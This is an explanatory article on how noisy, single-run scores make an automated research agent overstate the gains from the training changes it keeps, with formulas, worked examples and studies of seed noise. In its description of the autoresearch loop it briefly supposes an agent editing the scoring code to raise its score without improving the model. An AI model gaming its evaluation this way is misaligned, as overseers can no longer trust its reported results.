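# The winner's curse in automated screening of training changes

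## How an automated researcher tests training changes

A recipe for training a language model includes many choices that no theory settles, such as how big a step to take at each update, how many layers to stack, and how much text to process between updates. Researchers improve a recipe mostly by changing one thing, training a small model and looking at the score. AI agents can now do this unattended, hundreds of times over a weekend, but the scores are noisy. An agent that keeps the best-scoring changes from many trials selects partly for luck, so the gains it reports tend to be too large, and some of the changes it keeps may do nothing. Economists and statisticians call this effect the winner's curse.

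The best-known case dates from March 2026, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, left a coding agent to tune the training of a small language model for two days. VentureBeat reported that the agent tried about 700 edits and kept roughly 20. With all of them in place, a larger model reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, after 1.80 hours of training instead of 2.02, but how much of that gain is real still has to be checked.

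### The loop

Karpathy (2026) released *autoresearch*, a small public version of the system that runs on a single graphics processor (GPU). Three of its files matter. The first prepares the data and contains the code that scores the model, and the agent may not edit it. The second holds the model, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight updates) and the training loop, all of which the agent may rewrite freely. The third is a page of plain-English instructions that the human writes. The ban on editing the scoring code is essential because an agent that could edit it could raise the score without changing the model.

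In each cycle, the agent reads its instructions and the log of earlier attempts, thinks of a candidate change, such as a new learning rate or a different activation function, and edits the training file. It saves the edit in git, a version-control system, so that it can undo the change with one command. It then starts a screening run, which trains a model from scratch for five minutes, not counting start-up and compilation. At the end, the script prints the model's score on a fixed body of text. If the score beats that of the incumbent, the best recipe so far, the agent keeps the edit and the new recipe becomes the incumbent. Otherwise, it reverts the edit. If the run crashes, the agent logs the crash and reverts the edit. It can do about 12 runs an hour, or around 100 in a night.

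The code guide *Autoresearch* describes a simple decision rule in which the agent compares one number from one run with the incumbent's number. The rule requires no minimum margin and no second run, so an edit that wins by a tiny amount enters the recipe just as one that wins by a large amount does.

Limiting every run to five minutes makes very different edits comparable. A bigger model gets through fewer updates in that time, so it does better only if its size more than makes up for the missed updates. Karpathy concedes that results from different machines are not comparable, because a faster GPU fits more training into the same five minutes.

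*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) relays some critics' complaint that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated tuning that large labs have used for years. Karpathy replied that his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. In a Hacker News thread that simonpure opened, he added that the agent works in sequence and can home in on a good setting much as a binary search does, though he granted that many of its early changes only tuned existing settings. Both methods pick winners by noisy scores, so the dispute over novelty matters little for the statistics. Working in sequence does matter, because each new candidate depends on earlier scores from the same text, a practice called adaptive reuse.

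### Reading the score

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is one bit for a probability of one half, two bits for a quarter, and zero for certainty. Training lowers the training loss, which is the average loss on the text the model is learning from. The training loss makes a model that memorizes this text look better than it is, so researchers compare training recipes on text the models weren't trained on.

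An average per token is also unfair between models that cut text up differently, since longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions. Karpathy's script therefore adds up the loss over the whole evaluation text and divides by the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = total loss ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The script computes the loss with natural logarithms and divides by ln 2 to convert it to bits. A lower score is better. A byte has eight bits, so a model that scores 1.0 could in principle compress the text to an eighth of its size. The small models in these experiments score just under 1.

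The score also depends on chance. A network starts from random weights, and training may involve further random choices, such as the order of the data. A random seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. With another seed, the same recipe gives a slightly different model and score, and this variation is called seed noise. Thomas had tried several improvements on a small model, and the best gained only 2%. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (Thomas, 2026) trained seven more models to find out whether such gains were just noise. The results depended quite a lot on the starting weights and rather little on the later randomness.

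Karpathy's script sets the seed to 42 in every run. This makes a run easier to repeat, but chance still affects the comparison between two recipes. If a change widens a layer, the same seed produces different starting weights. The candidate's score then reflects good or bad luck in its own run, and the incumbent's score still includes the luck of the run that made it the incumbent.

The usual measure of such scatter is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. For example, five invented runs of one recipe score 0.9970, 0.9975, 0.9980, 0.9985 and 0.9990, for an average of 0.9980. Squaring each score's distance from the average, adding the squares, dividing by four (one less than the number of runs) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.0008. When scores scatter in a bell shape, about two thirds of them fall within one standard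 deviation of the average. With a standard deviation that large, a 0.0005 lead over the incumbent, from a single run of each, is very weak evidence that a candidate is better. Prime Intellect, an AI company that tested models on a similar task in August 2026, warned that improvement and seed noise were hard to tell apart.

In *autoresearch*, the score comes from one fixed file of about 21 million tokens that never enters training. Most people would call this file the validation set, but "selection set" is more accurate because its scores decide which candidates stay. Keeping the file out of training guards against memorization by the model, but not against the effect of the agent's own choices. After hundreds of comparisons, the surviving recipe is the one that did best on this particular text. A held-out set, in the strict sense, is text that no selection decision has used. If a recipe looks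 better on the selection set than on held-out text, the difference is its inflation.

The field uses these terms more loosely. *AutoScientists* (2026), a paper on teams of agents that work on the same training task, lists a "held-out" file of about 21 million tokens as test data. Here "held-out" means held out from training. If the agents also use scores from that file to decide which changes to keep, it is a selection set, even though the paper calls it test data.

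### What Karpathy's agent found

The first chart Karpathy published covers 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15, according to Garry's List. A reader in the Hacker News thread noticed that the last of the 15 was labeled "random seed 42 -> 137".

That edit doesn't change the recipe, so its true value as an improvement is zero. It probably did lower that one model's score, and an exact rerun of the same code might well give the low score again, but the next edit to the model changes how chance affects the score. The loop recorded the edit alongside the real improvements because its rule uses only the score. adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, notes that some gains from one session did not replicate in the next, and quotes Karpathy: "These things are fragile." Seed 137 was among the changes that failed to help again.

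A longer overnight session made 126 runs and brought the score from 0.9979 down to 0.9697, a drop of almost 3%. A total like that combines steps of very different sizes, as the chain of accepted changes in *AutoScientists* illustrates. Halving the batch size, the amount of text per update, lowered bits per byte by 0.0090. A later change to the optimizer lowered it by 0.0011, and a shorter attention window by 0.0005. The batch-size gain would probably survive a repeat, but the attention-window gain, one seventeenth as large, is much harder to trust from a single run.

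The agent ran the 700 trials over two days on a 12-layer model. Karpathy said it caught oversights in attention scaling and regularization that he had missed when working by hand. According to AI Productivity, he then tested the 20 or so kept changes himself and found that their gains added up when the changes were combined. He then put all of them into a 24-layer model and measured its "time to GPT-2".

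The documentation of *nanochat*, Karpathy's code for training small chat models, defines that measure as the time a machine with eight H100 GPUs needs to train a model that beats GPT-2's CORE score of 0.256525. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), describes CORE as a combination of 22 evaluations, including well-known question-answering benchmarks. The drop from 2.02 to 1.80 hours is an 11% reduction. A further round brought the time to 1.65 hours by 14 March, according to RepoPilot.

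This is a much better test than the loop's own, because the model was twice as deep, trained for hours, and was scored on a set of tasks instead of the bits per byte that the agent had been optimizing. Twenty changes that had scored well only by chance would be very unlikely to produce an 11% saving under those conditions, so a good part of what the agent found was probably real.

But the combined time doesn't show how much each of the 20 changes contributed. Five of them might have produced the whole saving while the others did nothing or did slight harm. Karpathy tested the changes separately, but how much those tests show depends on how many runs each change got, which neither VentureBeat nor Kahn reports. The combined time alone is not enough to support VentureBeat's statement that the improvements "transferred perfectly."

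The 2.02-hour entry had a CORE score of 0.2571, about 0.0006 above the threshold, so a small variation in CORE could decide whether a run of a given length passes. The leaderboard also cannot show whether the gains measured in the small model were too large, because it records hours, while those gains were hundredths and thousandths of a bit per byte.

### The winner's curse

A commuter tries ten routes to work, one morning each, and the fastest takes 22 minutes. That route is probably one of the better ones, but luck probably also helped, with green lights and no delivery vans. The commuter adopts it, and it usually takes 25 minutes. Every timing was correct, and a route picked at random would on average have matched its timing. The overestimate comes from picking the route because its timing was the best. In the screening of training changes, the winner's curse is the upward bias in a candidate's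 measured gain when the agent chose the candidate because that gain was high. A candidate's overstatement is its measured gain minus its true gain.

The idea of the winner's curse comes from auctions. Thaler (1988) credits it to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who wrote about bidding for drilling rights in 1971. *On Competitive Bidding* quotes them as saying that "the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize". The economist Robert Wilson had considered the problem in 1969. In a classroom experiment described in Futility Closet's *The Winner’s Curse* (2015), students bid on jars worth $8.00 each. Their estimates averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so the winners overpaid even though the group as a whole underestimated the value. The original paper, *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, found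 that the curse grows with the number of bidders and with uncertainty about the item's value. The same problem arises when choosing among options without rival bidders, where it is called the "optimizer's curse", a term that *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) traces to a 2006 paper by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler. In a *Correction to* that paper's simulation results, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks when the options' true values are further apart. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the older phrase to loops in which a model keeps whatever scores better.

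The winner's curse applies directly to training recipes, with candidate changes in place of bidders and seed noise in place of uncertainty about the jar's value. A loop that tests 700 candidates in five-minute runs has plenty of both. The curse is weaker when one candidate is much better than the rest, but such candidates are scarce in a well-tuned recipe.

### Size, existence and reach

"Is the gain real?" runs together three questions, and a change can pass on one and fail on another.

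The true gain of a change is the average difference it would make over many seeds, and a single winning run will usually overstate it. The size of the gain matters even when a change clearly helps, because an edit that complicates the code may be worth making for a 1% gain but not for 0.2%. Overstated gains can also mislead anyone who judges the pace of automated research by its reported totals. According to Kahn, Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, let the loop run overnight on company data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments. Readers can't tell from that figure how much of the gain would disappear in a fresh run.

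The gain from seed 137 is not real, and the label makes this obvious because it names a random seed. A useless change to the learning-rate schedule, however, looks just like a useful one in the log. Keeping a useless change clutters the code, and because the agent plans its next experiments from that log, it may also spend hours elaborating an idea that never worked.

A change could help with every seed and still help only on this text, at this model size, in five-minute training runs. In the project's online discussion, a researcher asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. Another user doubted that the fall from 0.9979 to 0.9697 was noticeable, and Karpathy answered that the gains were "real and substantial". His larger plan also depends on gains carrying over to larger models, since he expects swarms of agents to tune small models and promote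 the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones. The agent may also have achieved some of the 11% by refitting an old recipe to new data, since the 2.02-hour record was only days old and came from a switch to a new dataset.

Repeating a training run with fresh seeds helps show whether a change has an effect and how large that effect is. Finding out whether the effect holds on other text takes a different experiment, because even a hundred seeds scored on the same 21 million tokens would test the change only on those tokens.

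## How noisy a comparison between two training recipes is

The difference between a candidate's score and the incumbent's includes the random variation of both runs. If the runs are independent and each score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or about 1.4σ, because variances (squared standard deviations) add. A change that does nothing will beat a fresh run of the incumbent about half the time. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, tested this on a version of *autoresearch* for Apple computers. They renamed one variable in the training script, which doesn't change the computation, and compared 20 runs of the renamed script with 20 runs of the original in pairs. The renamed script scored better in eight of the 20 pairs.

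### Sources of noise

In 20 runs of Zanolini and Le's unchanged recipe that differed only in their random starting weights, the scores had a standard deviation of 14.0 thousandths of a bit per byte. The order of the training data matters too, and because a short run ends long before the data does, the order also determines which documents the model sees. In 20 runs with the order varied, the standard deviation was 18.5 thousandths. This is about a third higher, but the 95% interval for the ratio of the two standard deviations runs from 0.83 to 2.10, so 20 runs of each kind are too few to show that varying the data order adds noise.

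Hardware arithmetic can make two runs differ even when they share a seed. A computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 comes to 1. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads and may combine the pieces in a different order each time. The rounding errors are tiny, but every update builds on the one before, so the difference between the two models can grow. Programmers can force a fixed order, though this usually slows training. Zanolini and Le's figures include this source of variation without isolating it, because they used a different seed for each run.

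The score also depends on which checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, the researcher evaluates. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) evaluated the last 30 checkpoints of a billion-parameter model, and its accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged over 1.7 points. They also trained ten such models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). A lab can therefore use the checkpoints from a single finished run to find out which benchmarks are noisy. Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints reduces the variation between checkpoints, but it doesn't remove the effects of starting weights and data order, which those checkpoints share.

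When training runs have a fixed wall-clock budget, the speed of the machine affects the score. One of Zanolini and Le's runs finished 19 updates in its five minutes instead of 20, and so lost a twentieth of its training. Differences between machines can be larger. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, the student blogger djdumpling (2026) describes work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public race to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. The baseline took 80.4 seconds on one machine and 85.9 on another, while repeats on the first machine varied by only about 0.1 seconds. If an agent always runs candidates on the faster of two machines and the incumbent on the slower one, repeating the runs won't average out the difference.

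The evaluation text is itself a sample. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 75% has a standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate, such as an average) of about 1.4 points from the choice of questions alone. When the model has to write out its answers, they may also vary between attempts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that this happens in code generation even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model always choose its most probable next token.

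### More items or more runs

A formula in *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of game-playing agents trained on random maps, sorts out which remedy works for which source. Put in terms of language models, with R training runs, M test items and K answers per item, the variance of the average score is:

σ²(run)/R + σ²(run × item)/(R × M) + σ²(answer)/(R × M × K) + σ²(item)/M

The run variance covers everything that makes one trained model better overall than another from the same recipe, including starting weights, data order, rounding and timing. Only R divides it, so adding evaluation text doesn't reduce it. The item variance arises because some items are harder than others for every model, and only M divides it. Of the two middle terms, one covers items that suit one trained model better than others from the same recipe, and the other covers differences between repeated answers. Both shrink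 with more items or more runs.

Suppose the run part of the error is 4 points and the item part is 1.5 points, and ignore the two middle terms. A single run then has a standard error of 4.3 points. Making the test ten times as long reduces this only to 4.0, while averaging ten runs on the original test reduces it to 2.0.

Scoring both recipes on the same items removes most of the item variance from the comparison, because a hard item lowers both scores. The remaining item variance comes from items that favor one recipe over the other, and only more items will reduce it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated this effect for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. Two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to reach significance at the 5% level if the analyst treats their scores as unrelated. Comparing them problem by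 problem, and averaging over many answers to each problem, reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points. Wang groups variation between training seeds with variation between repeated answers, but the remedies differ, because a hundred answers from one trained model don't show what another seed would have produced.

Heineman and colleagues found that adding questions beyond about 1,000 brought diminishing returns on some benchmarks, and that 300 questions from ARC Easy gave a steadier score than about 30,000 questions written by a language model. In *autoresearch*, both recipes are tested on the same 21 million tokens, so most of the remaining noise probably comes from the training runs.

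### How large the noise is

Zanolini and Le's main experiment took 26 five-minute runs on a Mac mini. They tested halving the batch size, doubling one learning rate and halving the depth setting in every combination, with three seeds for each changed recipe and five for the unchanged one. Pooled over all the recipes, the standard deviation was 38 thousandths of a bit per byte. Halving the depth gained 353 thousandths and halving the batch size gained 121, both clearly larger than the noise. The estimated gain from doubling the learning rate was −2, with a 95% interval from −17 to 13, so the change may have helped slightly, hurt slightly or done nothing.

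A standard deviation of 38 thousandths is larger than the total improvement of 28 thousandths from Karpathy's 126-run overnight session. But the Mac mini completes only 20 updates in five minutes with the unchanged recipe, and Zanolini and Le did not test whether longer training is less noisy. The speedrun suggests that it is. Over ten runs of 1,440 updates each on eight data-center GPUs, djdumpling measured a standard deviation of 0.00145 nats per token, where a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms. At four to five bytes per token, that is about half a thousandth of a bit per byte, or roughly a thirtieth of the standard deviation on the Mac mini with the unchanged recipe.

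If the setup in *AutoScientists* had as little noise as the speedrun, its 0.0005 gain from a shorter attention window was about one standard deviation, and its 0.0090 gain from halving the batch was much larger than the noise. If it had as much noise as the Mac mini, a single run couldn't distinguish either gain from noise. A researcher therefore can't assume that σ measured on one setup applies to another.

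Noise also changes with the amount of training data. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes fine-tuning a text classifier and testing it on 1,065 items. With a fifth of the data, the standard deviation between seeds was 1.59 points, more than the 1.23 points of sampling error from the test items. With half the data it was 0.73 points, and with all of it, four seeds scored between 86.8% and 86.9%. Both standard deviations between seeds are rough, because each comes from only two seeds.

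In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model with about 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They spent several weeks building new training corpora because accuracy would not rise, then retrained one configuration, changing only the seed. Runs with three different seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been interpreting from single runs. They estimated the sampling error from their 1,000 test items at plus or minus 3.4 points and the variation between training runs at roughly twice that. Two scores close together and one far below look more like an occasional failure than an even scatter, and a bell curve describes that kind of noise poorly. The length of the model's reasoning, however, hardly changed between seeds.

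### Sharing seeds between recipes

Two recipes can share some of their luck. If both start from the same weights and read the same documents in the same order, a lucky start may improve both scores, and the subtraction removes whatever they have in common. When each of n seeds serves once for recipe A and once for recipe B, the variance of the average difference is:

(σ²(A) + σ²(B) − 2ρσ(A)σ(B)) / n

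Here ρ is the correlation between the two recipes' scores across seeds. If both recipes are equally noisy, the variance simplifies to 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. A correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance to a tenth, so ten shared seeds give the same precision as a hundred separate ones. A correlation of zero doesn't reduce the variance, and a negative correlation makes the comparison noisier than it would be with independent runs.

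Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 for runs that shared a seed in a simulated economy where a government learns its tax policy. With 22 shared seeds, the paired 95% interval for one policy's effect on wealth inequality ran from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent widened the interval to run from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

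Sharing seeds between recipes may reduce noise much less in language-model training. Zanolini and Le repeated their batch and depth changes with ten new seeds, using each seed for all four recipes (unchanged, smaller batch, less depth, and both). They wanted to know whether the two changes together gained more than the sum of their separate gains, and they had predicted in writing that the 95% interval for the surplus would exclude zero. The interval included zero, running from −13.5 to 154.8 thousandths. The standard error was 37.2 thousandths, compared with about 39.8 for four independent sets of runs with the same scatter, so sharing the seeds reduced it by only about 7%.

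Part of the reason is that a seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, and a recipe with differently shaped layers turns that sequence into different weights. Even with identical starting weights, a new learning rate changes the first update, and training can magnify the difference until the two runs share little of their random variation. Unequal noise also limits how much a shared seed can help. In this experiment, the standard deviation was 11.1 thousandths for the unchanged recipe and 111.9 for the recipe with both changes. The difference between independent runs of the two has a standard deviation of 112.4, and even a perfect correlation would lower it only to 100.8.

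Two recipes can share a data order more easily than starting weights, because changing the width of a layer doesn't change which document comes next. A faster recipe will still get through more of the data in five minutes, and a different batch size will split the same documents into different updates.

Sharing seeds helps only if the comparison covers many of them. *Memory or a Clock?* fixed 30 shared seeds in a written plan before any run started. In *autoresearch*, the agent sees only seed 42, so it can't distinguish an edit that helps in general from one that happens to suit that seed, and it can't estimate σ.

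### The same idea in different code

So far, a candidate change has meant one particular piece of code. But researchers usually want to know whether an idea works, and the same idea can be coded in many ways. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They fixed written specifications of ideas such as early stopping or removing uninformative features, then had AI agents write separate programs for each specification. The study covers 3,048 attempts to turn a specification into a working program, on 31 tasks that involve predicting a category from a row of a table.

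In the largest round of the study, the accuracy of programs for the same idea had a standard deviation of about one point. Between 69% and 83% of the programs scored exactly the same on all three training seeds, so rerunning one program with new seeds would have missed most of this variation. Some of the variation arose because the test was small, which made the scores coarse. In one typical case, the scores of 12 programs ranged from 86.25% to 87.50% on 160 items, a gap of two items. But some programs really were better than others, because those that did better on one part of the data also tended to do better on another, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68 for the two ways of running the agents.

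Ning and colleagues then compared keeping a winning idea's code with having the idea implemented again from scratch. They picked the idea with the best average over five programs and kept its highest-scoring program. On new test data, that program beat new implementations of the same idea by 0.38 points when the agents worked under tight limits and by 0.45 when they had more freedom. Both 95% intervals exclude zero, but much of the advantage from keeping that particular implementation came from a few tasks, and on the median task it was only 0.02 to 0.03 points. Among programs that a model judged faithful to the specification, leaving out one task reduced the advantage with the freer agents from 0.33 points to 0.01.

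When a loop keeps the code itself, as Karpathy's does, the gain from a well-written program is real and stays in the recipe. But if someone reports that the idea is worth 1%, another team that writes its own version may not get the same gain. An agent can also wrongly drop a good idea after one clumsy attempt.

With J programs for an idea and K seeds for each, the variance of the idea's average score is σ²(program)/J + σ²(seed)/(J × K), so extra seeds reduce only the second term. In this study, the best use of computing time was one seed per program. A second seed became worthwhile only when writing a program took about 10 to 13 times as much computing time as training it once. Averaging over five programs did not lead to detectably better choices of ideas than relying on one. Language-model training has far more seed noise than the small table models in this study, so it would probably favor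 using more seeds per program.

### How many runs a small gain needs

Suppose that a researcher trains each of two recipes n times, and that the true gain is δ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The researcher accepts the gain as real if the measured difference is more than z_α standard errors from zero. With z_α = 1.96, a useless change passes 5% of the time, counting differences in both directions. To catch a real gain 80% of the time, the true gain has to lie a further z_β = 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. Setting δ equal to (z_α + z_β) × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives:

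n = 2(z_α + z_β)²σ²/δ²

With these values, n is about 15.7 × (σ/δ)². The table applies this to five-minute runs at the usual rate of 12 an hour.

| True gain | Runs per recipe | Runs in total | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 16 | 32 | under 3 hours |
| σ/2 | 63 | 126 | 10.5 hours |
| σ/4 | 251 | 502 | 42 hours |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. Checking a single change worth a quarter of σ would take most of the two days in which Karpathy's agent tried 700 changes. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis for coding agents that shows the same pattern, with about 9 runs needed to detect a gain of two points and about 36 to detect a gain of one point.

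The usual handful of seeds is enough to detect only large gains. With five runs per recipe, only gains of about 1.8σ or more can be detected reliably. With eight, the number djdumpling used for ideas that had survived a single screening run, a gain of one σ would be detected only about half the time. Testing only for improvement, not for harm, reduces the number of runs needed by about a fifth. Earlier runs of the incumbent can also be reused. When there are many of them, checking a gain of one σ takes only about 8 new runs instead of 32, but the old runs stop being useful once the next accepted edit replaces the incumbent.

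The formula also requires a value for σ, and an estimate from only a few runs is imprecise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that, for a 90% chance of detection, they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. Both were beyond their budget. Their σ of 4.4 points came from three runs, and its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7. Over that interval, the number of seeds needed for the 6.3-point effect ranges from 3 to about 400. When the two recipes are unequally noisy, σ²(A) + σ²(B) replaces 2σ², so a candidate noisier than the incumbent requires more runs than the incumbent's scatter would suggest.

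Some contests avoid the many runs needed to confirm small gains by not counting those gains. Parameter Golf, a competition to train the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes, requires a new record to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, with enough runs to establish this at p < 0.01, according to OpenAI's *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?* That margin is more than three times the standard deviation in the speedrun.

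OpenAI waives the requirement for pure speed optimizations, which make the same computation run faster and can easily be timed repeatedly. In the speedrun, timings are much less noisy than losses. After djdumpling modified the attention layers and cut 30 updates from the schedule, the run was 0.55 seconds shorter and the loss 0.00076 nats lower than the baseline's. The blog post gives p ≈ 0.0014 beside the loss figure, but that value fits a test against the race's limit of 3.28. A test against the baseline, with ten runs of each recipe, gives p ≈ 0.2. By the formula, detecting the time saving would take two runs per recipe, and detecting the loss difference about 44.

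## Why the best score overstates the gain, and by how much

The size of the winner's curse depends on how many candidates a loop tries, how much they truly differ, and how noisy the runs are. A simple model gives a formula for the overstatement in terms of these three quantities.

### The selection model

Call a candidate's true gain Δ, and count it as positive when the change lowers the bits per byte. The true gains of an agent's proposals have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of s. Screening adds noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of e:

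measured gain = Δ + noise

Assume that true gains and noise both follow bell curves and are independent of each other. Assume also, for now, that the incumbent has had so many runs that its average score is practically exact. Then all the noise comes from the candidate's own run, and e is the σ of a single run.

Because variances add, the measured gains have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), so they are more spread out than the true gains. The share of their variance that comes from real differences is the reliability:

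h² = s² / (s² + e²)

The reliability also converts a measured gain into a best guess at the true one. The covariance of true and measured gains is s², since the noise is independent. Dividing it by the variance of the measured gains gives the slope of the line that best predicts the true gain, and that slope is h²:

expected true gain = μ + h² × (measured gain − μ)

Animal breeders use the same relation to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring, and h² is their symbol for heritability. The relation holds for the winner as well as for a candidate picked at random, because selection uses only measured gains, and once a candidate's own measured gain is known, the other candidates' scores add nothing to the prediction.

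It remains to work out how high the winner scores. Let κ_K be the average of the largest of K random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. (A common shortcut, √(2 ln K), gives 3.72 for 1,000, which is too high.) On average, then:

winner's measured gain = μ + κ_K × √(s² + e²)

winner's true gain = μ + κ_K × h² × √(s² + e²)

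overstatement = κ_K × e² / √(s² + e²)

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* derives these formulas for loops that rewrite a model's instructions, and the bias in its experiments was about the predicted size.

### A thousand candidates

Suppose an agent screens 1,000 candidates once each, with e = 0.001 and s = 0.0005 bits per byte, and the average candidate has no effect (μ = 0). These values are invented, but the noise is about twice the speedrun's and far below the Mac mini's.

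The measured gains have a standard deviation of 0.00112, so the winner's measured gain over the incumbent is about 3.24 × 0.00112 = 0.0036. The reliability is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, so the winner's true gain is only a fifth of that, about 0.0007, and the overstatement is about 0.0029.

The winner is still probably an improvement. Among candidates that measure 0.0036, the true gain averages 0.0007 with a standard deviation of about 0.00045, so roughly 95% of them help. The agent would be right to keep the change, but it should report the expected gain of 0.0007 instead of the measured 0.0036.

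The winner is also unlikely to be the best of the 1,000. The best candidate has a true gain of about 3.24 × 0.0005 = 0.0016. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates three quantities that people tend to confuse. The winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by 0.0029, which is the selective winner's curse. It exceeds the best candidate's true gain by 0.0020, which is the global winner's curse. The difference of 0.0009 is the regret, the gain the agent loses by not finding the best candidate.

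A large experiment doesn't remove the bias if the leading options are close together. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) point out that the bias depends on how large the gaps between the best options are compared with the noise. Their main example is JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites in the 1980s. The original study didn't report standard errors for individual sites, so Andrews and colleagues estimated them from its other results and used them to simulate the trial. When the training had no effect anywhere, the best-looking site's estimate was too high more than 99.9% of the time, because the highest estimate is below zero only if all 13 are. The median bias was over $2,750 in earnings. With more realistic differences between sites, it was still nearly $2,000, and the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the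 truth only about 80% of the time. Near-ties are normal with 1,000 candidates. In the example above, the two best true gains are only about 0.00015 apart, a seventh of the noise.

### More candidates or more seeds

Averaging n runs of each candidate divides e² by n. The table shows how the example changes with the number of candidates and runs per candidate, with gains in thousandths of a bit per byte.

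| Candidates | Runs of each | Winner's measured gain | Winner's true gain | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.72 | 0.34 | 20% |
| 100 | 1 | 2.80 | 0.56 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.62 | 0.72 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 4.31 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 2.29 | 1.15 | 50% |
| 250 | 4 | 1.99 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.48 | 1.06 | 71% |

When μ = 0, adding candidates raises the measured gain, the true gain and the overstatement in the same proportion, so the share of the measured gain that is real stays the same. Returns also diminish quickly. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 candidates takes 9,000 more runs and improves the final recipe by 0.00014.

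Three of the rows use 1,000 runs in total. Among them, screening 1,000 candidates once each gives the largest measured gain but the smallest true gain. Screening 100 candidates ten times each gives a measured gain less than half as large but a true gain almost 50% larger. With these values of s and e, the best way to divide the runs evenly is about ten per candidate. If the candidates differed more, fewer runs per candidate would be enough.

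### When the incumbent's score is wrong too

If the incumbent has had only one run, that run's error affects every comparison. If the run scored 0.001 worse than the incumbent's true average, all 1,000 candidates look 0.001 better than they should. The shift doesn't change which candidate wins, and it averages out over many such batches, so the formula for the average overstatement still holds. Within a batch, though, trying more candidates doesn't reduce it.

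The incumbent's error is the same for every candidate, so the reliability for choosing among them is still 0.2. Adding the incumbent's variance to each candidate's, as though the errors were independent, gives e = 0.0014 and understates the reliability as 0.11.

The error no longer averages out once the incumbent is a former winner. Suppose the agent keeps the best of the 1,000 along with its lucky score, then tries 1,000 variations on it. The variations share the incumbent's true quality but not its luck. On average, an edit that does nothing will look 0.0029 worse than the incumbent, and one that truly gains 0.001 will still look 0.0019 worse. The best of the new batch will measure about 0.0036 − 0.0029 = 0.0007 better, which happens to equal its average true gain.

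The second step's reported gain is therefore right on average, but the total is overstated. The logged improvement over the two steps is 0.0043, of which 0.0014 is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* uses the term lock-in for the possibility that an incumbent's lucky score blocks real improvements in this way. Rerunning the incumbent before the next batch and using the new score removes this barrier, but the next winner's gain will then be overstated in full again.

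### When a few candidates are very different from the rest

The model's weakest assumption is that true gains follow a bell curve. Most edits to a tuned recipe might do nothing, while a few matter a lot. Suppose that 99% of the candidates have no effect and the true gains of the other 1% have a standard deviation of 0.005. The overall s is still 0.0005, so the formula still gives a reliability of 0.2. But the winner will usually be one of the ten or so candidates with an effect. Its measured gain will be nearly 0.008, and 96% of that will be real, whereas the formula would cut it to 0.0016.

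For lower scores in the same batch, the formula overestimates the true gain. A candidate that measures 0.003 is most likely useless and scored well by chance, and its expected true gain is 0.0004, not the 0.0006 the formula gives.

Extreme failures cause a worse mistake. If ten of the original 1,000 candidates break the training and lose 0.05 each, s rises to about 0.005 and the reliability to 0.96, which suggests that almost all of the winner's gain is real. But the winner comes from the other 990, where the reliability is still 0.2. This problem arose in the experiments in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* because a few of the rewritten instructions were catastrophic. An analyst should therefore remove failed runs before estimating s, or estimate it from the better half of the scores.

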